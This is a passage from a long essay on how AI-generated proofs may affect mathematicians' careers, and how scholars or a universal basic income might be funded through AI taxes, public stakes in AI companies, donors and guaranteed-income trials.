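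Universities are still hiring mathematicians. In October 2026 Boston University advertised for an assistant professor of mathematics to start in July 2027 on $120,000 to $140,000, subject to final approval (National Association of Mathematicians, 2026). The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Mathematics Jobs* lists a permanent post at Berkeley and several 2027–28 openings at the University of California, Los Angeles. These notices don't show whether there are fewer posts than a year ago.

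Tenure and cautious hiring would delay any effect. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, a July 2026 post from Washington University in St. Louis, suggests watching graduate enrolment, because students can react to poor prospects long before a department cuts a position. It estimates that this signal is perhaps five to seven years away. Judging by the October survey, a much shorter wait seems likely.

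### Working for the AI companies

Some mathematicians are moving to AI companies. Alpöge works at Anthropic, and Tsimerman announced at his Fields Medal ceremony in July that he would take leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Bessis reports that many younger mathematicians are joining AI companies and says he would probably do the same in their place.

Other mathematicians sell their time to AI companies. The Handshake AI offer that Harris quoted works out at $1,850 to $4,000 for a ten-hour week. Over a 50-week year that would be $92,500 to $200,000, at least as much as the average American mathematics lecturer earns from a full-time job. But Handshake promised work only for February, "with likely extension". The work is teaching a model to do what the mathematician does, so a firm that succeeds needs less of it, or needs it only from people with knowledge the model still lacks.

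Comparing prices makes the position look weaker still. According to Chu's *Mathematicians need to act*, ten results that OpenAI published in August cost roughly $2,000 in computing at the company's public rates, which would pay for about eleven hours of a mathematician's time at Handshake's lowest rate. The $2,000 probably understates the full cost, because it covers only successful runs and leaves out whatever the company spent on failures, on building the model, and on the experts who checked the answers. Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* puts the Navier–Stokes proof at millions of dollars' worth of computing, on models that nobody outside OpenAI can use.

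Baker worries that mathematics will become less accessible. It used to be cheap to pursue, which is why a retired amateur could take part. If the best work comes to need expensive computing, pursuing mathematics will depend more on equipment that people outside a few companies may not be able to afford.

Harris points out that the million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis is less than Google spent on AI every ten minutes in 2025, and thinks AI companies want the prestige of a proof because it attracts investors. If so, Anthropic pays Alpöge for prestige, which is roughly what Cosimo de' Medici wanted from Galileo. Such patronage can provide a very good living, but few people get it, and it lasts only as long as theorems impress investors. Bessis expects the AI-for-mathematics companies to move on to something that makes money.

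### When theorems stop earning jobs

In early August, OpenAI invited about 40 mathematicians to its San Francisco offices to discuss what people would do once AI was better at research than any of them. Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". In his worst case, as The Washington Post describes it, AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts, and their expertise is "totally lost". He thinks this outcome is unlikely but wants mathematicians to act as though it could happen.

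Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI who helped to organise the meeting, listed gentler futures that came up there. Mathematics might become like software engineering, with hundreds of people and AI systems working on one problem, or like physics, with AI as the particle accelerator. It might also become like running a museum, where people choose the best of what AI discovers. People would still have jobs in all three, but in the first two somebody else would probably choose the problem they work on, and making that choice themselves is much of what Deligne and Harris valued.

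Bessis gives a more detailed account of how decline would work. He thinks the real product of mathematics is understanding, which nobody can measure, so the profession has always rewarded theorems instead. This worked because hard theorems required new ideas, which made solving a big conjecture good evidence of new understanding. Bessis's own best idea was a pair of definitions, in a paper he never submitted. He made his reputation by using one of them to prove a well-known conjecture in his field.

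AI can produce a theorem without the understanding that used to come with it. Bessis's example is a theorem about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, for which Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal. Volunteers had spent years translating the proof into Lean as clear, reusable code. Early in 2026 the company Math Inc built on their work, finished the translation with AI, and published about 200,000 lines that people could hardly use. Someone still had to make the proof intelligible, which was the useful part, but could no longer get credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert in translating proofs into Lean, advised young people to choose less glamorous projects that companies were less likely to destroy.

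The journal system that gives mathematicians credit for their proofs is also under strain. Scientific American reports that editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, and Mordecki reports that at least one journal has suspended submissions. Bessis predicts a bad few years in which "Students will desert. Money will dry up." He expects human mathematics to survive in a changed form, and wants mathematicians to tell the public now that the goal was always understanding.

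His diagnosis seems right about careers but less convincing about money. Mathematics departments use theorems to decide whom to hire, but the number of posts depends mostly on undergraduate enrolments, as Baker also points out. If hiring committees can no longer judge candidates by their papers, they will need other evidence, but they will still have posts to fill.

Mathematicians' research time is less secure than their academic posts. If papers no longer show anything about their authors, a dean has one more reason to stop paying for the time to write them. If the dean did stop, mathematicians would keep their jobs but lose the freedom to pursue their own questions.

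### Adapting and refusing

Etingof and Gerovitch (*Mathematics of the Future*, 2026) think mathematicians are in a better position than many other professionals. They expect people to keep formulating questions and interpreting results, and they expect AI to expand the uses of mathematics, including in AI safety. They also give several financial reasons.

The first is teaching. Universities still teach in person, even though students have had excellent online lectures for years. Etingof and Gerovitch infer that universities don't simply choose the cheapest way to deliver information. They also count on inertia, which protects tenured professors much better than doctoral students looking for a first academic job.

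A noticeable share of mathematics posts also depends on endowments, which donors gave for academic mathematics and universities generally can't spend on anything else. This is the most secure item on the list because the money doesn't depend on results or students. But a $4 million gift that pays out 4.5% a year yields $180,000, enough for about one professor. Most such gifts are at rich universities, so endowments could sustain mathematics at Princeton without doing much for a state college in Ohio.

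Etingof and Gerovitch also note that people with mathematics doctorates have always found good jobs outside universities because of their analytical skills. This made the doctorate a low-risk choice. But those jobs are knowledge work too. If AI is good enough to threaten professors' jobs, it probably also threatens bank analysts' jobs, so mathematicians could lose both options at once.

Their last argument is that human mathematicians form an "intellectual reserve". Koberda gives a related reason for keeping one, which is that people need to understand mathematics if they want to know what is going on around them. This argument supports public funding even if machines do all the research. But a country might decide it needs only a few hundred people who can check AI results in each important field, a small fraction of the tens of thousands who now teach mathematics in American universities.

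Etingof and Gerovitch respect colleagues who avoid AI but say that "there is no button to opt out". Weinreich thinks departments could make opting out possible by banning AI from student work, reserving some posts for mathematicians who don't use it, valuing AI-free papers more highly in promotion, and spending more on seminars and conferences. Weinreich also suggests replacing authorship with co-ownership, which any mathematician could earn by showing an authoritative understanding of a result, even years after publication.

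Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology, wants a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems, according to *News, rumors, gossip* in Harris's newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. Chu and Weinreich agree that mathematicians have power because their field runs its own refereeing and hiring, and so can decide what counts.

Over 100 mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and it had about 700 members by the end of the month. Milder positions have drawn far more support. About 8,000 people endorsed a statement in which Fields Medallists described a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians, and more than 3,000 had signed the Leiden Declaration by August.

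Sixteen researchers from 15 universities wrote that declaration, which appeared in June, according to Leiden University (2026). It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for the correctness of their results, and not name AI systems as authors. According to The Next Web, it also warns that people may come to choose questions because machines can handle them, rather than because experts think they matter. Harris, who helped draft it, equates the "autonomy" it defends with unalienated labour. The declaration is voluntary and does not oblige universities to fund anyone.

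Weinreich's proposals go further, but they share a limit. A department can decide whom to hire, but a dean or a legislature usually decides how many posts it has. Reserving one post in four for people who avoid AI changes who gets hired without adding posts. It might even reduce the number of posts if a dean concludes that the department has chosen to be less productive. Weinreich would probably reply that a profession must be able to demonstrate human understanding if it wants to be paid for it.

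### Axioms about people

Koberda and Kontorovich argue from the worst case, granting a strong form of the Solved Axiom in which AI also chooses better questions than people and explains its answers better. Their Doom Premise is that demand for human experts then vanishes, and their Training Premise is that nobody will want mathematical training either, from undergraduate degrees to doctorates. Kontorovich tries to refute both premises with three axioms about human beings.

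The Value Axiom is that people capable of deep, extended thought have richer lives on the whole, though not necessarily more money. The Training Axiom is that pure mathematics is one of the best ways to develop that capacity, and the Learning Axiom is that people who want to learn deep mathematics mostly want to learn it from other people. If all three are true, some people will seek out human experts to teach them, and somebody will have to train those experts. This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone wanting theorems. Because the students would pay, Kontorovich can also concede the Funding Premise, that outside money for human research disappears.

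Kontorovich also doubts that machines would keep producing mathematics that nobody reads. AI could write thousands of moving novels, but if no one read them, "who would pay the electric bill?" Koberda is more cautious, because an AI system might use an unread theorem to develop a technology that people want.

Koberda challenges the Value Axiom more strongly. Learning mathematics is often unpleasant and inefficient, and if AI has already found every path, people might look for enrichment elsewhere. Koberda would prefer to start from what the two call the Epistemic Axiom, that people must keep enough deep understanding to evaluate what machines produce. Kontorovich readily accepts it because the Value Axiom follows from it. But Kontorovich set out to predict what people will choose for themselves, without having to persuade society of anything, whereas a claim about what people must do requires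 someone to act on it and pay for it.

The evidence for the Training Axiom is thin. Kontorovich mentions Abraham Lincoln, who studied Euclid to learn what it means to demonstrate something. A philosopher or a lawyer could make a similar case for their own subject, so a student who wants a sharper mind would have no special reason to choose mathematics.

### Whether students will pay for human teachers

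For the Learning Axiom, Kontorovich cites the pandemic, when schools taught millions of children over video and most of them disliked it, and the disappointing history of massive open online courses. Both are good evidence that people don't like learning alone in front of a screen, but weaker evidence that they need a mathematician in the room. A university could seat twenty students together with an AI tutor and a graduate to supervise, and they would have the company that the video lessons lacked. The online courses also consisted mostly of recorded lectures, which, unlike an AI tutor, can't answer questions.

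Bessis quotes contrary evidence from Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. Swaminathan gets fewer tutoring requests than before and sees fewer students in office hours, and students do very well on homework but far worse on exams. Office hours are free, yet students seem to be choosing AI over human teaching. Kontorovich could fairly reply that these students want answers, while the axiom is about people who want to understand. That may be true, but the axiom would then cover only a small part of the people who now pay for mathematicians.

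The department in the earlier example has 10,000 enrolments a year and 40 professors. Suppose 800 of the enrolments are in advanced courses, for students who want the deep mathematics Kontorovich has in mind. A professor who teaches four of these courses a year, with 20 students in each, covers 80 enrolments, so the advanced courses support ten posts. The other 30 posts depend on future engineers, economists and nurses who take calculus or statistics because their degree requires it. If their faculties decide that AI can teach those courses, or that students no longer need them, the department shrinks to a quarter of its size. The Doom Premise would still be false in that case, because some demand for experts would remain.

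Mordecki asks this about the other faculties, questioning whether an engineer could catch an AI assistant's mistakes without ever learning the rules of differentiation. Mordecki leaves the question open and says that employers will decide whether mathematicians are necessary. An engineering school concerned about bridge safety may want its students to learn more mathematics than before, since someone has to notice when the AI is wrong, but a business school may not.

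Doctoral training raises a similar difficulty. A group of ten professors with thirty-year careers needs only one replacement every three years. Kontorovich notes that even before AI, the vast majority of people with mathematics doctorates did not become tenured professors, and many earned more outside academia. Those outside jobs made it reasonable for hundreds of people a year to start a doctorate. Without those jobs or outside funding, a mathematics doctorate would become something people paid for to enrich their lives. Some people would still pay for one, but they would mostly be those with money or another livelihood that AI had not taken.

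### Whether universities would cut at the same time

Kontorovich accepts that mathematics could lose its place through bad decisions, but thinks the damage would correct itself. Some educators decided long ago that calculators had made the times tables unnecessary, and their pupils suffered, while others kept teaching the tables. Similarly, some universities might close their mathematics departments, but they would notice that those that kept theirs did better. This correction works "as long as not everyone at the same time" makes the same mistake.

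Koberda replies that a lot depends on that phrase. A correction that takes decades might come too late, because nobody would be left to teach the teachers. Koberda mentions that the University of Chicago considered replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, though it apparently did not go ahead.

The evidence from other subjects supports Koberda on one point. Universities make their decisions separately, but they face the same shocks. American economics departments cut their hiring together, and so did history departments, without any order from Washington. Hiring did not fall to zero in either subject, and history job adverts rebounded after the pandemic year before declining again. So a joint cut of about a third looks quite possible, but a joint closure looks much less likely.

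Kontorovich's correction also requires applicants and employers to notice that graduates of universities that keep mathematics think better than graduates of those that drop it. It might take ten years of graduates for the difference to show, and rankings and budgets change faster than that.

Tenure would slow a collapse. A mathematician who gets tenure in 2026 could still be teaching in the 2050s, so the large fields would keep their experts for a generation even if hiring stopped now. Small specialities are more fragile, because if only a dozen people understand a subject and none takes students for ten years, a few retirements could end it.

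Graduate students may turn away from mathematics before universities cut it. Kontorovich sees a safeguard in many institutions choosing independently, but students everywhere read the same news at the same time, so their choices may not be independent. In the October survey, 77% of early-career mathematicians said they felt less motivated to do research, a decline that did not require any university to close a department.

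## Who could pay if employers stop

If students stopped enrolling and companies stopped buying research from people, anyone who wanted to spend their life on intellectual work would need another source of money. The fourth premise is that nothing else will supply the income, time and training. Income is the easiest of the three to price. But people who say that a rich society could afford to provide it often confuse keeping a small profession of scholars with giving everyone enough to live on without a job, so that anyone with an interest can pursue it.

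### What each aim would cost

It would cost the United States $10 billion a year to pay $100,000 each to 100,000 scholars, about twice the number of people who now teach mathematics in its colleges. The cost would be $37 per adult, or 0.03% of the country's gross domestic product of about $32 trillion. The National Science Foundation already spends nearly $10 billion a year. Offices, libraries and students might double the cost, and biologists would also need laboratories, but the total would still be a small part of the federal budget.

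If the government paid each of about 270 million adults $20,000 a year, somewhat more than the official poverty line for a person living alone, it would spend $5.4 trillion a year. That is 17% of GDP, 540 times the cost of paying the scholars, and slightly more than the federal government collected from all sources in the 2025 fiscal year. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) similarly estimated that paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all federal revenue at the time.

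Replacing existing benefits would offset some of this cost. Social Security, the state pension system, pays out about $1.6 trillion a year, and food stamps, unemployment benefit, tax credits for low earners and similar help add very roughly $0.3 trillion. Abolishing all of these would cut the cost to about $3.5 trillion, or 11% of GDP. But the average retired worker gets nearly $25,000 a year from Social Security and would lose almost $5,000. Compensating about 53 million retired workers for that loss would cost at least another $250 billion. Public health insurance would also have to continue, because an 80-year-old could not pay for private insurance out of $20,000 a year.

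But the gross cost exaggerates the burden, because most of the people who pay for a basic income also receive it. National income is about $27 trillion, or $100,000 per adult, so a flat 20% tax on it would raise the full $5.4 trillion. Someone with an income of $100,000 would pay $20,000 and get it back. Someone with $40,000 would gain $12,000, and someone with $500,000 would lose $80,000 on top of current taxes. If AI doubled output, the same payments would cost about 8% of GDP.

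A small scholarly profession is affordable by almost any standard, but paying everyone a livelihood would require a large rise in taxes, a much larger economy, or both.

### Taxes on AI and on its owners

Governments in rich countries get most of their revenue from taxes on work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect this revenue to shrink just when more people need help, and want the main tax burden to move away from labour. One candidate is a tax on consumption, which would reach the owners of machines when they spend their profits. Lockwood told Bloomberg Government (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*) that it could raise a lot even if earnings plummeted, as long as spending stayed high. But people on a basic income would pay it too. If the tax took a fifth of everything they spent, $20,000 would buy only $16,000 of goods.

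Other proposals would tax AI directly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a token tax, a surcharge that customers pay each time they use a model. It is named after the token, the fragment of text by which AI companies charge. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, has proposed a surcharge of 10% of token charges, reserved for displaced workers, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has floated a 3% tax on model revenue, according to The AI Daily Brief. For every $100 billion that customers spend on AI, Weinberg's tax would raise $10 billion, which is enough to pay all 100,000 scholars but would give each adult only $37.

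In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that a tax on computing is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance. Companies use computing to make other things, so taxing it pushes them towards worse ways of making them. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* adds that protecting jobs conflicts with raising money. A tax high enough to slow the use of AI would reduce its own revenue, and one that raised a lot of money would probably not stop companies from replacing people.

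Korinek and Juelfs suggest taxing pollution, to reduce it, and things such as land, whose supply doesn't shrink when taxed. They also suggest taxing unexpected gains from the new technology. Such a tax doesn't discourage investors who bought shares before anyone foresaw the boom, since they would have bought them anyway, but it does discourage later investors who expect to be taxed.

### Shares in the machines

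A government could also own part of the companies. Alaska is the working example. It began putting some of its oil revenue into a fund in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, roughly $110,000 each. Drawing 5% a year would give each resident about $5,500, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000 because the state spends most of the money on public services.

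Sanders notes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that Norway's fund, also built on oil, is now worth more than $2 trillion. That is about $360,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. Drawing 3% a year would yield nearly $11,000 per person, though Norway spends the money through its ordinary budget. So even one of the richest public funds in the world wouldn't pay everyone $20,000 a year at that rate.

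Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make the largest American AI companies hand over half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give every American more than $1,000. Paying each adult $20,000 at the same rate would take a fund of $108 trillion, well above the value of all the shares on American stock exchanges in 2025. Young, fast-growing companies also rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay people. If the companies' value fell, the fund would lose money too and the payments would shrink, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses.

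In a milder proposal, OpenAI has offered the US government a 5% stake, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants other large AI companies to make the same offer, according to Euronews' *OpenAI offers the US government a 5% ownership stake* (2026). Morin (2026) values OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion. Altman had earlier suggested an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, according to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Sanders's estimate implies that the companies in his bill are worth $14 trillion. At that value, the tax would raise $350 billion in shares every year, and after two decades the public would own a large part of the industry.

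Alternatively, people could own the shares themselves, but Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2019 survey in which 47% of American families had no money in the stock market, even through a pension. Under a law passed in 2025, the federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each baby born from 2025 to 2028 (Fortune, 2026). Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, has promised to add one share, worth $165 at the time, to each of about two million children's accounts (Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*).

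If $1,000 grew at 5% a year above inflation, it would be worth about $24,000 after 65 years and could then pay about $1,200 a year. A person would need $400,000 to draw $20,000 a year at the same rate. These accounts could make a generation slightly better off, but a 25-year-old mathematician whose job disappeared in 2051 would get very little from them.

### Donors and the AI companies themselves

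Private donors supported scholars long before income tax existed, and they could do so again. An endowment that pays out 4.5% a year would need about $220 billion to provide $10 billion a year. American colleges already had nearly $900 billion in endowments in 2024, although they have promised most of it to other purposes. Fortune reported in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth and that employees have pledged billions of dollars in shares, but nobody has said how much of this would support scholars in fields such as number theory.

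The companies also give money directly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for fellowships for people early in their careers to help spread the benefits of AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers grants of up to $100,000, about the salary of one of the imagined scholars, for work that builds on OpenAI's policy ideas. A scholar who wanted to study something else would need other funding.

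The table compares these sources, assuming that each fund pays out 5% a year.

| Source | Money a year | Per American adult | Scholars at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% levy on each $100 billion of AI revenue | $3 billion | $11 | 30,000 |
| 10% surcharge on each $100 billion of token charges | $10 billion | $37 | 100,000 |
| OpenAI's 5% stake | $2.1 billion | $8 | 21,000 |
| Sanders's fund | $350 billion | $1,300 | 3.5 million |
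| Anthropic's two programmes, if it spent everything in one year | $0.35 billion | $1.30 | 3,500 |

Even the smaller sources could support thousands of scholars, but the largest would cover about three weeks of the $20,000 income for each adult.

At around 5% unemployment, Anthropic's plan recommends training grants, insurance against lower wages and broader investment accounts. At 10% it mainly recommends longer unemployment insurance, and it reserves basic income and public wealth funds for unprecedented levels. But a mathematician who loses a post and takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed. The plan also asks governments to watch wages and underemployment, but most of the country's mathematicians could change occupation without noticeably changing any of these figures.

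### Who would go on working

Korinek and Juelfs ask what a planner who wanted the greatest total welfare would do as machines took over. Everyone in their model values leisure and gets less out of each extra dollar as they grow richer. In simplified form, the planner asks someone to work an hour only if

w × m + e > d

Here w is the value of what the person produces in the hour, m is the welfare from one more dollar, e is their enjoyment of the work, and d is the welfare they lose by giving up an hour of leisure.

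Suppose d is 10 points. A cleaner produces $25 an hour and an accountant produces $60, and neither gets any enjoyment from the job. A mathematician also produces $60 an hour but gets 12 points of enjoyment. The table shows the left-hand side of the formula for each of them as society becomes richer and a dollar matters less.

| | $1 adds 0.5 points | $1 adds 0.25 points | $1 adds 0.1 points | Output worth nothing |
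|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 12.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Accountant | 30 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Mathematician | 42 | 27 | 18 | 12 |

The cleaner stops first, when a dollar adds 0.25 points, because society loses little output and the cleaner gains an hour of free time. The accountant stops when a dollar adds 0.1 points. The mathematician never stops, even when a machine proves every theorem better, because the enjoyment alone outweighs the lost leisure. Welfare systems that make low earners work for their benefits do the reverse. This arrangement can also leave a more productive person worse off than a less productive one. The planner gives everyone the same income, so once the cleaner has stopped, the accountant who still works has less free time and no more money. The mathematician is better off than either of them.

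No real government could do this, because it doesn't know how much anyone enjoys their work, and people would have reasons to lie about it. A basic income comes closer than a work requirement, because it lets people who do know decide whether to quit or carry on for little or no pay.

For people who love their jobs, though, replacing the salary may not be enough. Korinek and Juelfs show that someone who gets enough out of their work would want more than their whole salary to give it up, and that some people wouldn't give it up for any sum. A mathematics lecturer whose salary was replaced with $20,000 would be worse off, and might be worse off even if it were replaced in full, if the lecturer could no longer do the work.

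In the model, the mathematician can keep working because enjoyment comes from the work itself. In practice, much of it depends on things somebody has to provide, such as a seminar, a telescope or students. Theorem provers wouldn't stop a mathematician on a basic income from thinking, but the closure of a department might, and an astronomer could lose all access to a large telescope. The model also treats enjoyment as independent of whether the output is worth anything, which many of the mathematicians who wrote in 2026 would dispute.

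In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, the philosophers Althorpe and Finneron-Burns are more optimistic. They argue that income, skill, community and meaning come from work only because people now spend so much of their time there. With a guaranteed income and far more free time, people could get all four elsewhere. They think only social contribution is inherent to work. This seems right about income and plausible about skill, but their argument concerns what is possible in principle. Somebody would still have to set up and pay for whatever replaced the mathematics department.

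### Why an affordable income might never come

The planner in the model wants everyone to be well off, but governments respond to pressure, and much of the pressure ordinary people can apply comes from others needing their labour. Strikes stop factories, armies need soldiers, and governments depend on taxes that workers pay. Otto von Bismarck introduced state pensions in Germany in 1889 partly to keep workers from turning to socialism, which would have mattered less to him if German industry had not needed their labour.

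If AI does the work, a strike stops nothing, and a government that gets its revenue from a handful of AI companies has good reason to please them. Rebellion might not help either. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that trained soldiers are more likely to object to unlawful orders than a fully automated army of drones. It would then hardly matter whether a basic income took 17% of output or 1%, because it would be a gift that the giver could stop.

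Some oil states already depend little on their citizens' work. Equatorial Guinea's government relied far more on foreign oil companies. The country became one of the richest in Africa per head after companies found oil there in the 1990s, and its government could easily have ended extreme poverty. But in 2006 about three-quarters of its people were below the national poverty line.

People who don't work already have a great deal of political power. American pensioners get about $1.6 trillion a year, though most of them do no paid work, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. About three-quarters of American citizens over 65 voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. People who lost their jobs to AI would still be able to vote and would have more time to do so.

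Pensions are weaker evidence than they seem, however. Workers support them partly because they expect to grow old themselves and because pensioners paid in for decades. Neither reason would lead workers to support a 30-year-old who had never had a job. Workers' taxes also pay for pensions, so the money comes from the group that still has bargaining power. Votes protect people only as long as those who control the army and the money obey the result. If the bargaining argument is right, they may not.

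Another reply is that the public could secure a stake in AI companies now, while employers still need people. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll in which most Americans said AI companies should give up half their stock. OpenAI offered 5% as political pressure on the company was rising, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Ethan Zuckerman (*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026) suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation. If he is right, the public still has something to bargain with.

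Supporters of a dividend hope that the people who receive it will protect it. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* argues that the Alaskan model turns a distant public fund into a cheque that households defend. Alaskans do defend it, but not always successfully. In 2016, after the oil price collapsed, the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, and the legislature has since usually paid less than the original formula would give, which in 2025 would have been more than $3,000. The dividend has survived in a smaller form, which is probably a fair guide to what voters can achieve when a government wants the money for something else.

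Scott Stanford, an investor, objects in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* that all these plans leave the shares with the government. Sanders's fund would have a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. If citizens had lost their bargaining power, they would have to trust these seven people to keep paying them. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could also change property law.

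People outside the United States couldn't vote on the matter. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so a Belgian like the young Deligne would have no claim on a fund like Sanders's. The British member of parliament Liam Byrne wants a national AI dividend fund for Britain (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026), but Britain has few AI companies of that size to take shares in. Korinek and Juelfs think a basic income should ideally include everyone in the world, and calculate that even $100 a year per person would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021.

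Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how generous countries are to people who have no power over them. In 2024 rich countries gave about 0.3% of their national income. An equal share of American income would pay for the 100,000 scholars about ten times over, but would cover less than a fiftieth of a $20,000 basic income. If people lost their bargaining power and had to rely on goodwill alone, it could quite possibly support a small scholarly profession, but almost certainly not a livelihood for everyone.

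### Who would choose the scholars

A basic income would go to everyone, but with a fund for 100,000 scholars, someone would have to decide whose curiosity deserved support. If a career lasts 30 years, about 3,300 places would open each year. American universities award about 58,000 research doctorates a year, so only about one new doctorate holder in 17 could get a place, even if nobody from outside the universities applied.

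At present, undergraduate enrolments largely determine how many academics each subject has, so no official has to decide whether the country needs another number theorist. A national fund would have to make such decisions every year, for number theory, Sanskrit and astrophysics. Its managers would answer to someone, and the federal government's cancellation of thousands of research grants in 2025 shows what can happen if that person or body dislikes a subject.

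Scholars could choose which of their peers to fund, much as they now review each other's grant applications and papers. Russell complained in 1932 that this forces people with original ideas to please their elders. Judging scholars by their papers has also become harder, because AI can write a paper that looks as good as an expert's. A committee could learn more about what candidates understand from interviews and talks, but these take time and favour fluent speakers. Donors can choose without a committee, but they tend to fund what interests them, as Cosimo de' Medici did.

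A lottery among qualified applicants would cost less and leave less room for favouritism. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded small grants this way since 2022, drawing from the proposals that pass its review. A lottery suits small grants better than livelihoods, because few people would spend six years on a doctorate for a one-in-17 chance of making a living from it.

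Texas has long used public wealth funds mainly for education, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). One of them, which holds oil land and investments, helps support the University of Texas and Texas A&M. The universities choose their own scholars, department by department, so no single office decides for the whole state. A public stake in AI companies could support universities in the same way, and unlike cheques to individuals, it would also pay for seminars, students and libraries. But the money would go to people whom universities had already accepted, and would not help an amateur who wants to start learning number theory at 50.

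## What people do with income that is not tied to a job

An amateur who wants to start learning number theory at 50 might benefit more from cash than from a richer university nearby, provided the cash led them to spend more time on number theory. Russell thought it would for anyone with enough curiosity. Sam Altman of OpenAI was less sure. In 2016, according to CBS News, he proposed a trial of basic income partly to find out whether people would "sit around and play video games" or "create new things".

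A trial in Texas and Illinois paid people on low incomes from November 2020 to October 2023. A German charity and the Irish government also ran trials at about the same time. All three chose recipients by lot, so the people who missed out show roughly what the recipients would have done without the money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the American results, and *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on work in Germany. The Irish comparison comes from Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* (2025).

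| | United States | Germany | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people on low incomes | 107 people living alone on below-average incomes | 2,000 artists and arts workers |
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month | €325 a week |
| Length | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years, then a six-month extension |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people on $50 a month | 1,580 people | 996 artists |
| Change in weekly hours of paid work | 1 to 2 fewer | about 1.3 fewer | 3.5 fewer outside the arts |

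### Low-paid Americans with an extra $1,000 a month

The American recipients were 21 to 40 years old. Their households had an average income of about $29,900 in 2019, and the payments raised it by about 40%. Recipients' income excluding the payments was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's, and they were 4.1 percentage points less likely to work. Their average working time fell by an hour or two a week, and most of the drop came from a few people who left their main job. For example, if four people in every 100 give up a 36-hour week, the average falls by about 1.4 hours.

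Participants used a phone app to record their activities in 15-minute steps on one weekday and one weekend day each month. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. *Key Findings*, an earlier summary from OpenResearch, the organisation behind the study, reports that they spent nine fewer minutes a day on their main job, three fewer on other jobs, and five more on driving. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small average increases in time spent on self-improvement, the category that would probably include private study.

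Recipients in the trial didn't earn more degrees. Those in their 20s seem to have studied somewhat more, and older recipients may have studied slightly less, but both differences could be due to chance. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* puts more weight on the pattern among younger recipients. It may be right, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

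A guaranteed income might also let people hold out for work that interests them. Among people looking for a job, recipients were 5.5 percentage points more likely to say that they would accept only interesting or meaningful work. However, Vivalt and colleagues asked so many questions that a few such differences would appear by chance. Recipients apparently didn't find better jobs. Across 35 measures of job quality, from wages to stress, the researchers can rule out all but a tiny improvement. Recipients also became more interested in starting a business, but it isn't clear that they started more businesses.

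Individual recipients did very different things. A recipient OpenResearch calls Lisa took a lower-paid job in a new field, lived partly on the payments, and was earning close to six figures two years later. Shawn had been working 72 hours a week and wanted to start a music company. He produced music alongside a job for the first year, then took a break, and told the researchers that he was mostly "playing a game really, but it's good". Maggie, a single mother of eight with two jobs, could have used the average gain in free time to watch most of a film every week, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*. Vivalt says there that she doesn't judge people who choose leisure.

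These averages could easily hide the people who matter most here, the few who might take up an intellectual interest seriously. If one recipient in 200 spent 30 hours a week on such an interest, that would be five people out of 1,000, and the average time spent on these interests would rise by nine minutes a week, which the diaries would probably miss. The same share of all American adults would be 1.35 million people, over thirteen times as many as the national fund for scholars would support. The trial is good evidence that most people on low incomes would not become scholars, but few people expected them to, and it provides very little evidence about how many would.

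### Three years of security in Germany

More than two million people registered for the German trial, which paid only people who lived alone and raised their household income by 46% to 110%. Bernhard and colleagues, who had access to employers' records, found no fall in employment and could rule out a change of more than five percentage points in either direction.

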